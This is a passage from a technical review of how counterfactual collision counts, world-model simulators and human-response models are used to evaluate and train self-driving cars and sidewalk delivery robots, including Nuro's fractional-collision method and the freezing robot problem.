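Most often, the car with the camera left its given path, for instance by stopping short. In other videos, the scene froze, or the two vehicles moved at the same speed and the gap never closed. Together these errors account for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In most of the rest, the other road user changed course or disappeared. In Vista's video of a van crossing in front of the car, the van vanished. In GEM's version of a recorded rear-end collision, the car in front accelerated away.

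When an agent is trained or tested in such a simulator, all these errors make a dangerous plan look safe, either because the simulator does not carry it out or because everyone else gets out of the way. An evaluator who counted only actual collisions would not learn that the plan was dangerous, no matter how long the simulation ran.

The researchers then trained their own model on a roughly even mix of ordinary driving and accident videos. It generated the collision in 86% of scenes at half a second. The comparison favours this model somewhat, because the 100 test recordings came from the same collection as its accident videos, though not from the part used for training. It also produced false collisions in 8% of 50 harmless clips from that collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. On 100 clips of ordinary city driving, none of the three models had a false collision rate above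 1%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for counting collisions. If 100 scenes in a million are about to end in a crash, a model with these rates would find about 86 of them and could add almost 10,000 that are not real. The model may still help an agent compare two plans in the same scene. In a trial with a pedestrian dummy on a cart, the researchers had each model rank two paths, driving on and braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model ranked braking first at all 30 decision points, while Vista did so at only 30% of them. Vista's videos tended to keep the dummy at a constant distance from the van, although a dummy cannot move out of the way. Before the crossing, the new model ranked braking first too early at three of 30 points.

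An evaluator who wants a counterfactual collision count from a world model can prescribe the other person's path instead of letting the model generate it. The new model also accepts a prescribed path for each road user. In 158 scenes with altered paths, sideways movement in its videos was about 96% of the prescribed movement for vehicles and 84% for pedestrians. The researchers used this control to steer people into or away from conflicts, but it could also keep someone on their reference path.

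### Who makes way on real pavements

All this matters in practice only if people really do much of the avoiding. For delivery robots, the available observations suggest that they do.

Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside commercial robots for a week at each of two sites in Seoul. People consistently had to give way. The robots rarely moved to avoid them, and instead sounded a car horn or played the recorded request that gives the paper its title. At the busier site, many people walked fast while on the phone, and few looked down far enough to notice a knee-high robot. Near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps were frequent. The robots there had been running for more than a year, so novelty does not explain the behaviour. However, Cheon and Shin were demonstrating a research method, and they describe their findings as partial and give no counts.

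For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) filmed ten shared paths over five days at Northern Arizona University, where Starship Technologies ran a fleet of robots at about 6 km/h. The researchers rated each encounter by post-encroachment time, adapted for paths without marked lanes. Encounters tended to be more severe when a robot crossed a person's intended path, and in those cases it was often the pedestrian or cyclist who took evasive action.

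In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) watched 25 pedestrians meet delivery robots in West Hollywood. Eleven veered, five stopped or slowed, and nine did not noticeably react. The sample is tiny, and the paper's figures do not quite agree, since it elsewhere counts 64% of the reactions as neutral. It also reports that 16% of the pedestrians stepped aside or veered although they had enough room to pass, so not every reaction prevented a collision.

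In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) note that earlier fieldwork in Europe, the United States and South Korea repeatedly found bystanders clearing space for robots and adapting to their movements. In the most extreme case, passers-by in Tallinn freed delivery robots stuck in snow. Brown and colleagues call this "accommodation work". People may have to do it even when the robot gives way, because a robot that stops abruptly can leave them unsure whether to go or wait.

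The evidence for automated cars is weaker and mixed. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) classifies 29,934 dangerous encounters by who gave way. The pedestrian gave way in 46.07% of encounters with automated cars and 37.15% of those with human drivers, but the automated car still gave way more often than the pedestrian. A learned model generated these encounters, so they show how that model behaves and cannot replace counts from real streets.

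Field data suggest that some drivers follow automated cars more closely than they follow human drivers. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several studies that found this, including an experiment with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt at Texas A&M University. It also cites a warning that data collected by automated cars may be biased. A driver who follows more closely has to react sooner when the automated car brakes, so he still does more of the avoiding, but partly because he chose to leave a shorter gap.

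None of these field studies reports how many of the people who made way would otherwise have been hit, or how often people fail to make way. Without that failure rate, nobody can convert a counterfactual collision count from a pavement into an expected number of injuries.

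## How often would a collision really have followed?

For cars, researchers have tried to estimate how often a collision would really have followed, which nobody can yet do for pavements. In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) took recordings of real conflicts and predicted in two ways how each would end. The first prediction assumed that the driver who had to respond never braked. The second considered a range of plausible responses by that driver and weighted each outcome by the probability of the response. The researchers work at Nuro, which develops self-driving software, and they use the second method to score that software.

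Schwall and colleagues accept that some of Waymo's simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, and that some encounters with no contact in simulation might have ended in a collision. Assigning a probability to each outcome would account for both possibilities.

### From a response to a fraction of a collision

The method handles two road users at a time and has five steps:

1. A program sorts the conflict into one of 32 types, such as a cut-in, and decides who is the initiator and who is the responder. The initiator makes the surprising move that starts the conflict, and the responder must act to avoid a collision. A car that brakes hard for no reason is the initiator, whoever the law would blame if the car behind ran into it.
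2. The program sets the point of reaction, which is the earliest moment at which the responder could have noticed the coming conflict.
3. It lists possible responses. Each has a reaction time, counted from the point of reaction, a rate at which the braking builds up, and a final braking strength. The probabilities depend on the type of conflict and on whether the responder is driving a car, driving a lorry or riding a bicycle.
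4. It simulates each response. If there is contact between two vehicles, it estimates how much the impact changes their speeds. Below 6 mph it records damage only, from 6 to 20 mph an injury, and above 20 mph a collision in the most severe class. For pedestrians and cyclists it uses the speed at contact, with limits of 5 and 15 mph.
5. It adds up the probabilities of all the responses that lead to the same severity.

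If response j has probability w(j), the last step is

P(severity k) = sum of w(j) over all responses j that end in severity k

Nuro defines a fractional collision as the cumulative probability of a collision of any severity, given a conflict. Adding the fractions from different conflicts gives an expected number of collisions.

In one of the study's examples, a cyclist rides past the stop line at a junction and into the path of a car. The cyclist is the initiator and the driver is the responder. The clock starts when the driver can see the cyclist and the cyclist has crossed the line. Half of the modelled responses avoid contact, 30% end in damage and 20% end in an injury, so the conflict counts as

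0.2 injury collisions + 0.3 damage collisions = 0.5 collisions

Ten conflicts like this one would produce five collisions on average, two of them with injuries. A no-reaction model would presumably give ten collisions, since even drivers who brake late hit the cyclist.

In the merge from the previous sections, the driver behind has 1.5 seconds to start braking. If one driver in ten took longer than that, the merge would count as 0.1 of a collision. Severity would be low even if the driver never braked. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so if the cars weigh the same and move together after the impact, each changes speed by 2.5 m/s (5.6 mph), which is just under the limit for an injury.

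### When the clock starts

These fractions are sensitive to the point of reaction. Roy-Singh and colleagues warn that their reaction times are valid only if timing starts at the right moment. By convention, it starts either when the driver has seen enough to recognise the conflict or when an all-knowing observer would recognise it. The second convention gives some drivers negative reaction times, because they responded to an earlier clue. People at Nuro check the program's choice by hand.

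Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, doubt that a fixed reaction time describes what drivers do. An often-cited review from 2000 had put typical braking reactions at about 0.7 seconds for hazards that drivers expect, 1.25 seconds for brake lights and 1.5 seconds for surprises. Markkula and colleagues studied recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a driver was closing on the vehicle ahead. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the situation reached a certain urgency, and sooner when it was more urgent. The measure of urgency was how fast the vehicle ahead grew in the driver's view relative to its apparent size, which is roughly one divided by the time to collision.

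By this measure, a merge 10 m in front of the faster driver has an urgency of 0.5 per second, and one 20 m in front has an urgency of 0.25. The second driver can be attentive and still wait a while before reacting. In the first merge, a driver with the older reaction time for surprises would react exactly at the limit of 1.5 seconds, while one who reacted within a second would have time to spare. Roy-Singh and colleagues take their reaction times for rear-end conflicts from Markkula's study and use different ones for cut-ins. Using separate times helps, but two cut-ins can differ in urgency as much as these two merges do.

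### Two collections of real conflicts

To test the method, Roy-Singh and colleagues needed conflicts with known outcomes. Some came from SHRP2, a study in which about 3,500 Americans drove their own cars fitted with cameras and sensors. In nearly 8 million miles of recordings, the researchers found 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions of the kinds they wanted, and selected 17 of the collisions and 65 of the near-collisions. The rest came from Nexar, a company that sells dashcam video, which supplied 131 collisions and 37 near-collisions in the final totals.

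They rebuilt each scene in a simulator and compared the real outcome with the outcomes from two models. In the no-reaction model, the responder cannot slow down after the point of reaction. The weighted model uses the five steps above.

| Scenes | Actual collisions | No-reaction model | Weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, 17 collisions | 17 | 17 | 12.60 |
| SHRP2, 65 near-collisions | 0 | 17 | 4.56 |
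| SHRP2, all 82 | 17 | 34 | 17.15 |
| Nexar, 131 collisions | 131 | 131 | 72.33 |
| Nexar, 37 near-collisions | 0 | 10 | 6.41 |
| Nexar, all 168 | 131 | 141 | 78.74 |

In the SHRP2 scenes, the no-reaction model doubled the number of collisions and made them more severe. None of the 17 actual collisions was in the most severe class, but nine of the model's collisions were. In seven of those nine scenes, the real driver had avoided a collision.

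The other two show that a reaction can matter even when it doesn't prevent the collision. Of the 17 actual collisions, ten were bad enough to injure someone and seven caused only damage. Without braking, 15 of the 17 would have been in one of the two injury classes. Some of these drivers braked too late to avoid contact but soon enough to make it less severe. A count of counterfactual collisions doesn't capture this difference, because each of these scenes counts as 1 with or without braking.

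The near-collisions give the closest answer to how often a collision would have followed. The no-reaction model produced a collision in only 17 of the 65 SHRP2 scenes. In the other 48, the two parties would have missed each other even if the responder had not slowed down. Johnsson and Laureshyn likewise found that people often take evasive action when no collision is coming. The initiator may also have helped avoid a collision, since the simulation keeps the initiator's recorded path.

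For the same 65 scenes, the weighted total is 4.56. If braking never causes a collision in the model, all of this must come from the 17 scenes in which not braking does, so each counterfactual collision in those scenes corresponds to an average of about 0.27 expected collisions. The same calculation gives 0.64 for Nexar, from only ten scenes, and about 0.03 for the five pairs of cars on Interstate 94 that Davis and colleagues studied. These samples are small and were chosen in different ways, but the range is so wide that a single conversion factor is unlikely to work for every kind of conflict.

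### Why the two collections disagree

The study's weighted total for the SHRP2 collection is within 1% of the 17 actual collisions. For the Nexar collection, the same method gives 40% too few collisions, while the no-reaction model, which looks less accurate for SHRP2, gives only 8% too many.

The no-reaction model performed about the same on both datasets, turning 26% of the near-collisions in SHRP2 and 27% of those in Nexar into collisions. It cannot overcount collisions in scenes that really ended in one, because it correctly gives each of those scenes a 1. SHRP2 therefore had much more room for false collisions, with almost four near-collisions for every collision, while Nexar had more than three collisions for every near-collision.

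The weighted model errs in both directions. It gives less than 1 to scenes that ended in a collision because the driver was slower than a typical driver, and more than 0 to scenes that ended well because the driver was quicker than some drivers would have been. The total is right only if these errors cancel. In the SHRP2 scenes, the model falls short by about 0.26 for each collision and adds about 0.07 for each near-collision. The errors cancel when there are about 3.7 near-collisions per collision, and the selected scenes had 3.8.

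The original search found 15 near-collisions per collision. If the 82 selected scenes were typical of all 530, the weighted model would predict about 59 collisions for the full set and the no-reaction model about 163. The actual number was 33. The weighted model would still be much closer, but its error would be far more than 1%.

That calculation may be unfair to the method, because the 82 scenes were not a random sample. Roy-Singh and colleagues chose them to represent the range of responders in the population, and a different sample of near-collisions might include more that everyone would have avoided. They also point out that an accurate total needs a representative share of near-collisions, which the Nexar collection lacked. Still, the company selected the scenes, built the model and reported the match. A stronger test would use every conflict in a fixed stretch of driving and have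 someone outside the company do the scoring.

The Nexar scenes were also harder to reconstruct. Roy-Singh and colleagues judged 17% of the reconstructions poor, mainly because the jolt of the original impact distorted the path when they extended it. The weighted model's most probable severity matched the actual severity in 51% of Nexar scenes, compared with 91% in SHRP2.

### A quarter of a million replayed miles

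Roy-Singh and colleagues then used the weighted model to test a version of Nuro's software. They replayed 250,000 miles of recordings from the company's test cars with this software in control. Pose divergence created conflicts that had not occurred on the road, so the recordings contained no responses to them. The weighted model supplied those responses from the point of reaction onward.

In six conflicts that the automated car started with another vehicle, the probability of a collision was above zero. These probabilities added up to 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 damage collisions, with nothing in the most severe class. In one conflict, traffic had stopped for a school bus, which gave the automated car a chance to turn right into the road. It entered the lane and then stopped for no good reason in front of an approaching driver. The weighted model gave a probability of 8.5% for an injury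 collision and 91.5% for none.

Taken literally, a total of 2.1 collisions in 250,000 miles is one every 120,000 miles. But Roy-Singh and colleagues write that no collision was likely over that distance. They explain that the score may be too high because the other vehicle still follows its recording between the point of reaction and when the modelled driver starts to respond. During that time, it may even speed up towards an automated car that wasn't there when the recording was made.

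They accept this inflation because they want to find faults that need fixing. A false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, but a missed fault could reach the road. This is a sound policy for a tool that searches for faults, but it means the total of 2.1 should not be read as a forecast.

The overestimate was easier to see for cyclists. In the replay, the automated car also started six conflicts with cyclists, and the model appeared to make injuries too likely. It assumed that a cyclist might brake but would never leave the recorded line. After viewing the scenes, the researchers concluded that a slight swerve might have been enough to avoid a collision. The earlier test could not have revealed this error because neither SHRP2 nor Nexar had supplied a scene in which a cyclist was the responder.

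The study also used the weighted model as a human benchmark for conflicts that somebody else had started. In 205 of the SHRP2 and Nexar scenes, the researchers replaced the human responder with Nuro's software. The original drivers had 103 collisions and the software had 26, about a quarter as many. That comparison overstates the software's advantage, because many of the scenes were included because a human had crashed. The weighted model gives a fairer comparison, though one less favorable to the company's own software. It estimates 68.42 collisions for typical drivers in the same situations, so the software had about two-fifths as many.

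### People who do not react

The responder in the weighted model is unimpaired and watching the conflict. Roy-Singh and colleagues say they model inattentive people separately to account for the remaining risk, but they give no separate totals for them. Some of the Nexar scenes failed the study's quality checks because the original driver had not reacted at all, and for such drivers the no-reaction assumption is correct.

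*New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* has figures that help show how often a collision would have followed. They come from the 100-Car study, which recorded 100 American drivers in 2003 and 2004. The table covers events in which a driver was in danger of hitting the vehicle ahead.

| | Crash | Near crash | Milder incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasive action | 7 | 0 | 29 |
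| Evasive action | 8 | 380 | 5,754 |

Drivers took no evasive action in seven of the 15 crashes (47%), but in only 36 of all 6,178 events (0.6%). If we leave out the milder incidents, the figure is seven in 395 (1.8%). The rate is higher among crashes because drivers who fail to react are more likely to crash. The 47% is therefore many times higher than the chance that a driver in a conflict won't react.

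The same table also weakens the assumption that a collision always follows when nobody reacts. Of the 36 drivers who did nothing, 29 did not crash. *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* calculates its conflict measure by assuming that nearly every driver in the table would have crashed without evasive action, which is hard to reconcile with those 29. Perhaps the 29 saw that they had no need to act, but then many of the 5,754 drivers who acted in milder incidents may not have needed to either.

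Later recordings confirm that drivers often do nothing before a crash. In *Crashing Left vs. Right*, Friedrich, Elias and Hunter (2017) studied SHRP2 crashes with an impact on the left or right of the participant's car. They found no reaction by the driver in 26.0% of the 96 crashes on the left and 23.5% of the 68 on the right. About a fifth of these crashes were with animals, which may give drivers less warning than cars do.

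Carney, McGehee and colleagues (2016), in *Using Naturalistic Driving Data to Examine Teen Driver Behaviors*, watched the last six seconds before 2,229 crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19. In rear-end crashes, the share of drivers who did not react rose from 13% in 2008 to 25% in 2014. Phones are probably part of the reason, since drivers were operating or looking at one in 19% of the rear-end crashes. In an earlier report on teenage drivers, the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety organisation, found that drivers did not react in more than half of the rear-end crashes that involved phone use. Drivers who were handling or looking at a phone looked away from the road for an average of 4.1 of the last six seconds.

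Even a small share of inattentive drivers can matter more than the slow reactions in the weighted model. Suppose an automated car causes 1,000 mild conflicts in which any attentive driver would brake in time, but a driver who did nothing would crash. The weighted model gives a total of 0. If 1% of drivers do nothing, which lies between the two rates from the 100-Car study, we should expect ten collisions. Here the counterfactual collision count of 1,000 is the right starting point, and what it needs is a multiplier. If q is the share of responders who do not react, the probability of a collision in one conflict is

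P = (1 − q) × P(attentive responder) + q × P(no reaction)

The weighted model gives the first probability, and the no-reaction model gives the second. Neither model gives q, which probably differs between motorways and pavements.

We have less evidence about pedestrians. In *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2021), 22 people crossed a street in virtual reality, where a vehicle suddenly approached. In 16 of the 40 crossings, the pedestrian never reacted. Most of these were in a scene where stopped vehicles blocked the view. There, 12 of 22 pedestrians did not notice the approaching vehicle, and it hit 11 of the 12. In an open scene, 14 of 18 reacted. The experimenters arranged each encounter to produce a conflict about two seconds after the vehicle appeared, so we can't use these rates for a delivery robot that approaches at walking pace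 in plain view. But people can fail to react because their view is blocked, even when they are paying attention, and an agent can cause this by coming out from behind something.

Counts of phone use are much larger, but they measure distraction, not its result. For *Validity across four common street-crossing distraction indicators to predict pedestrian safety*, Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024) filmed 25,436 adults crossing at 20 junctions in Changsha, China. Of these, 2,814 (about 11%) were using a phone. Other studies they cite found some kind of distraction, including conversation, in 6.4% to 43.2% of people crossing. *The indirect effects of smartphone addiction on accidental injuries* (2026) cites a range of 15% to 35% for phone use while walking or crossing.

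Most people on a phone probably still notice a robot in time. In the reward example from the first section, a robot gained by pushing through as long as fewer than one person in 60 failed to yield. If 11% of people are on the phone and everyone else yields, the robot stops gaining when about 15% of the phone users fail to notice it. None of these studies measured that percentage.

### Reactions that make matters worse

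Removing a reaction can also make an encounter look safer than it was. One of the quality checks in *Fractional Collisions* requires the outcome without a reaction to be at least as severe as the real one, because the researchers expect people to react sensibly. Of the 82 SHRP2 scenes, 81 passed all the checks. In the other, the driver's reaction had made the collision worse, and Roy-Singh and colleagues used that scene to improve their model of evasive manoeuvres.

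One scene in 82 can't be treated as a rate because of how the scenes were selected. The method is also likely to miss some harmful reactions, because it considers two road users at a time and its responders mostly brake. For example, it would not count a driver who swerves around a merging car and hits a cyclist in the next lane.

FMCSA's *CMV Driving Tips*, the US federal regulator's advice for commercial drivers, cites a 2005 study that found inadequate evasive action in 14% of safety-critical events. This category includes abrupt steering, which can cause a collision, but also weak braking, which is usually still better than none, so the 14% does not measure how often reacting does harm.

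In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, pedestrians reacted in 24 of the 40 crossings, and the vehicle still hit the pedestrian in seven of those. Stopping or stepping back avoided a collision in 11 of 13 cases, and running forward did in six of nine. In the other two, the pedestrian was startled and stepped off at an angle, and the vehicle hit both. One of those who ran forward had noticed the vehicle early but decided late, and moved the wrong way. Since the experimenters had set up a conflict each time, most of the seven would probably have been hit even if they had not reacted.

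A reaction can more easily do harm in a slower encounter. Suppose our pedestrian reaches the crossing point when the robot is still 1.0 m short of it. If she keeps walking at 1.4 m/s, their closest distance is about 0.81 m and there is no contact. If the robot startles her and she freezes there, it comes within the contact distance half a second later unless it brakes. Only the actual collision count includes this contact, as when a pedestrian steps aside into the robot's path. A robot that often startles people like this would score better on counterfactual collisions than on actual ones, however accurately we estimated the share of people who do not react.

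## Does the assumption make agents too cautious?

An agent trained with a counterfactual collision cost could learn to drive badly even if the cost counted every encounter correctly. On crowded pavements and busy motorways, people get through because others make room for them. An agent that treats everyone else's path as fixed can use only the gaps that already exist, and in dense enough traffic there are none. It then stops, takes a long detour, or waits at the end of a slip road until traffic thins. Roboticists raised this objection to motion planners years before Chen and colleagues built their simulator with an invisible robot.

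### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a planner rates every path forward as unsafe once a scene becomes complex enough.

One cause is that predictions get less certain further ahead. Suppose a robot's estimate of a pedestrian's sideways speed has a standard error of 0.3 m/s. Three seconds ahead, the standard error of her predicted position is 0.9 m. To be 95% sure of missing her, the robot has to avoid a band about 3.5 m wide, plus the width of their bodies, so two or three people are enough to block a pavement.

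Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that more precise predictions would not cure the problem, because a robot can freeze even when it knows exactly where everyone will walk. Suppose four people walk abreast towards a robot down a corridor 4 m wide, with their centres 0.9 m apart. The robot's radius is 0.2 m and theirs is 0.3 m, as before. Midway between two of them, the robot's centre would be 0.45 m from each of theirs, and it needs 0.5 m. Between either wall and the nearest person's centre there is 0.65 m, and the robot needs 0.7 m, so it can't get through. If the two people in the middle each moved 0.2 m aside, as people often do for one another, the robot would pass between them with 0.15 m to spare on each side.

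The paths in this example are reference paths, so a robot that drives at the row and relies on the middle two to step apart causes a counterfactual collision. Both sides agree on that but disagree about whether the robot should drive at the row anyway. The case for doing so, as summed up in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), is that a robot can't navigate a dense crowd effectively without a model of how it and the people around it jointly avoid each other. *TASC* (2026) accepts that planners without such a model freeze, but points out that ORCA, which leaves half of the avoiding to others, fails because real pedestrians don't reliably do their half.

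### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested the argument in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Their robot had to cross 6 m of floor while people fetched their lunch. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs with four planners and a human remote operator.

One planner was noncooperative. It predicted each person's path separately, as if the robot were not there, and looked for a fast and safe route between the predictions. Two others were cooperative. They assigned a probability to every combination of paths, including the robot's own:

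P(all paths together) ∝ ψ × P(path 1) × P(path 2) × …

The factor ψ shrinks when any two paths come close together at the same moment. So in the most probable combination, the people and the robot usually all bend their paths a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, and then the planner recalculates.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 80 (63%) |
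| Cooperative, one known destination per person | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Cooperative, several possible destinations | 108 | 21 (19%) |

The noncooperative planner's excess caution made the robot less safe as well as slower. The planner was unsafe in more than half of its runs at densities as low as 0.3 people per square metre, and in more than 80% at 0.55 and above. Above 0.8, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder, all three planners usually failed. Trautman and colleagues explain that the noncooperative planner had trouble finding safe paths through the crowd, so the robot crept along the walls, where it could not move precisely enough to avoid hitting something.

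The fourth planner drove straight towards the goal and chose only its speed, slowing or stopping whenever a collision was too likely. It was safe by design, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward.

These results are good evidence that a robot needs cooperation to cross a dense crowd, but weaker evidence that the cooperative robots did their share of the avoiding. The operator stopped a run as unsafe if the robot was within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, so a run in which the person did all the avoiding counted as safe.

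People also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. Its original body, a camera and a laptop at about waist height, was nearly invisible to the cafeteria's customers once the density rose above 0.3 people per square metre. The team gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people then responded well. A delivery robot at knee height may not get the same cooperation.

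### Sparse crowds and dense ones

Yao and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They trained their robot among non-reactive people with five different limits on the intrusion cost, and tested each version in 1,250 runs:

| Cost limit | Collisions | Time to goal | Path length | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.80% | 18.52 s | 25.24 m | 0.24% |
| 0.6 | 3.04% | 16.16 s | 22.96 m | 0.24% |
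| 0.8 | 5.44% | 13.60 s | 20.33 m | 0% |
| 1.0 | 5.68% | 13.53 s | 20.19 m | 0% |
| 1.2 | 6.24% | 12.97 s | 19.45 m | 0% |

None of these robots froze, and even with the strictest limit, only three of 1,250 runs exceeded the 50 seconds allowed. Caution did make the robot slower. Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.6 saved 2.4 seconds and added only three collisions, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 saved about as much time and added 30. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still works, though a designer who cares about speed might prefer 0.6. The versions all come from one training seed, so the difference of three collisions could easily be chance.

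The table shows how the intrusion cost affects a robot's speed, but not how the no-reaction assumption does. In another comparison, a robot trained without the cost limit took 13.35 seconds, and one trained with it took 17.54. Both had trained among non-reactive people, so the assumption can't explain the difference.

To measure how the assumption affects speed, we would have to train robots in both kinds of crowd and time them in the same one. Yao and colleagues trained robots both ways for their cross-test but did not report travel times. Their results show that neither group froze among reactive people, because every run ended in either success or a collision. The closest figure is from Santjoko and colleagues, whose robot travelled about 50% farther after training among non-reactive people. However, that figure measures distance, so it leaves out any time the robot spent standing still.

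Simulated crowds are also much sparser than the cafeteria. Yao and colleagues put 20 people in 144 square metres, or 0.14 per square metre, which is about a quarter of the density at which the straight-line planner stopped, so freezing should be rare. Nishimura and Yonetani varied the number of people in a smaller space, a circle of about 50 square metres. Their comparison robot, which could avoid people but not ask them to move, ran out of time in 0.2% of tests with five people, 3.2% with ten and 15.8% with 15. With 20 people it timed out less often, but collisions nearly tripled, so some runs may have ended in a collision first.

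Density, too, is only part of the explanation. In Yao and colleagues' sparse crowd, where nobody reacted to any robot, a rule-based planner that treats people as repelling forces ran out of time in 62.96% of runs, and ORCA did in 4.64%. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a learned policy that reached its goal in 88% of runs among 30 people who did not respond to it and collided in the other 12%, so it never ran out of time. A learned policy can evidently cope with a fairly busy crowd that makes no room for it, though with more collisions.

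Training among people who ignore the robot may even discourage it from stopping, since they walk into it when it stands still. It learns to go round them instead. Yao and colleagues describe a test case in which their robot moved out of the crowd at the start, while the one designed by Liu and colleagues headed for the goal and was soon surrounded. Going round is easy in a simulated square that contains only people, but in the cafeteria the way round led along the walls.

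### Waiting for a gap in traffic

A car joining a busy road often has no way round. Suppose cars pass at random, and that a merging car needs a gap of six seconds if nobody slows down for it, but only three if the driver behind does. If q cars pass per second and the car needs a gap of T seconds, its average wait is

(e^(qT) − 1 − qT) / q

Suppose also that each second of waiting costs the agent 0.1 points and each counterfactual collision costs 1 point.

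| Average time between cars | Wait for a 6 s gap | Wait for a 3 s gap | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5.6 s | 1.1 s | wait for 6 s |
| 2.5 s | 19.1 s | 2.8 s | take 3 s |
| 1.5 s | 74.4 s | 6.6 s | take 3 s |

An agent trained only among non-reactive drivers waits for a six-second gap in all three rows, because every shorter gap it tried ended in a collision. The delay hardly matters on a quiet road, but it grows very quickly as traffic gets denser. An agent that trains among reactive drivers and is penalized for counterfactual collisions waits on the quiet road and merges on the busy ones. As before, the penalty has to be set correctly, or the agent will merge in front of drivers who aren't looking.

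In a real traffic jam, even 74 seconds would be optimistic. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020) simulates a slow urban jam with gaps of 1 to 6 m, while most cars are four or five metres long. An agent that merges only when a gap is large enough without other drivers making room could wait until the jam clears.

*Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested lane changes in heavy traffic with cooperative drivers. Two planners that calculate a path from a model of the traffic completed 28.43% and 35.98% of the lane changes. Their results on other measures were good, so they mostly drove acceptably but failed to get into the lane. A policy that learned by trial and error, without predicting anyone's movements, completed 90%. This fits the objection, since the learned policy had practised among drivers who would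 let it in. But the methods differ in many ways besides their assumptions about other drivers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to cooperation.

Evaluators can easily miss this kind of failure because a car that never merges has no collisions. Its waiting also doesn't affect the average travel time if they include only successful runs, as Yao and colleagues do. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) therefore counts time-outs alongside collisions and travel time.

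### How other people respond to a cautious agent

An agent that stops unexpectedly to avoid one collision can cause another. Suppose an automated car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 4 m/s² for a pedestrian who was not going to cross, and a driver is following 10 m behind at the same speed. If the driver doesn't react, he hits the car after 2.2 seconds. A counterfactual collision cost encourages this stop if it covers only the people ahead of the car. If it also covers the traffic behind, it penalises the stop, but applying the no-reaction assumption literally penalises necessary stops too, because a driver who never reacts will hit any car that stops in front of him.

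A time limit on the simulation helps. With a two-second limit, the car can brake at 4 m/s² without a penalty but incurs one if it brakes harder than 5 m/s². It can then stop gently for a doubtful pedestrian but has a reason not to brake hard.

Among pedestrians, the problem is more often confusion. In the cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues found that people could not easily interpret a robot that had stopped completely, because it might have been switched off or waiting for them. Their cooperative robots turned on the spot when somebody blocked the way, which showed that the robots were looking for a path.

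People may also learn to take advantage of an agent that always gives way. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport planning, argued in 2018 that pedestrians who know an automated car will stop for them have nothing to fear from stepping out in front of it, so cautious cars could become very slow in cities. These pedestrians have the same incentive as the robot in the reward example, which gained by pushing through when almost everyone yielded. Nishimura and Yonetani borrow the term "sucker outcome" from game theory for the result of repeatedly giving way to somebody who doesn't.

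The simulations in this section cannot show whether this would happen, because the simulated people follow fixed rules and never learn how much the robot will give way. Nishimura and Yonetani suggest adding pedestrians who actively clear a path for themselves. In one real case, a cafeteria customer who was playing rather than impatient noticed that the robot was turning to look for a clear path, and kept moving round with it to stay in front.

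Such exploitation would show up in the car's travel times but not in a counterfactual collision count. When a pedestrian steps out and the car brakes for her, the car has prevented the collision, so the count stays at 0 however often this happens.

### Relying on people without counting on them

One compromise is to train the agent among a mixture of people. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning* builds such a mixture in stages. Some agents learn to merge and others learn to keep their lane, and each stage adds drivers who have learned to deal with those from previous stages. In the most advanced version, the merging car meets 50 other road users from six stages. The simulator used for the H2INT policy has a setting for the share of pedestrians who respond to the robot, so designers could also create a mixed crowd there.

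A mixture by itself produces only an average. In the reward example, a robot that loses 3 points by giving way should push through whenever fewer than 10% of people fail to yield. If it can't tell who has noticed it, it will then push through in front of everyone, including people who haven't noticed it.

An agent does better if it can work out which drivers have noticed it. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* gives each driver a cooperation level. At level 1 a driver always yields to the merging car, and at level 0 he ignores it, as the no-reaction assumption supposes. In between, he yields only if the merging car will reach the junction far enough ahead of him. One of the policies the paper compares receives only positions and speeds, while another also receives every driver's true level, which no real car could know. The difference in their performance would indicate how much an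 agent could gain by inferring the levels.

The crossing encounter shows how inference could work. Suppose one pedestrian in 50 has not noticed the robot, and that 90% of those who have noticed it slow down within two seconds. If she has not slowed by then, the probability that she has not noticed is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

The robot can still avoid her if it brakes before about 2.25 seconds. It could therefore hold its speed until two seconds, then drive on if the pedestrian has slowed, as 88% do, and brake if she hasn't. That is much faster than giving way to everyone, and it would hit nobody as long as the robot's sensors and brakes responded within a quarter of a second.

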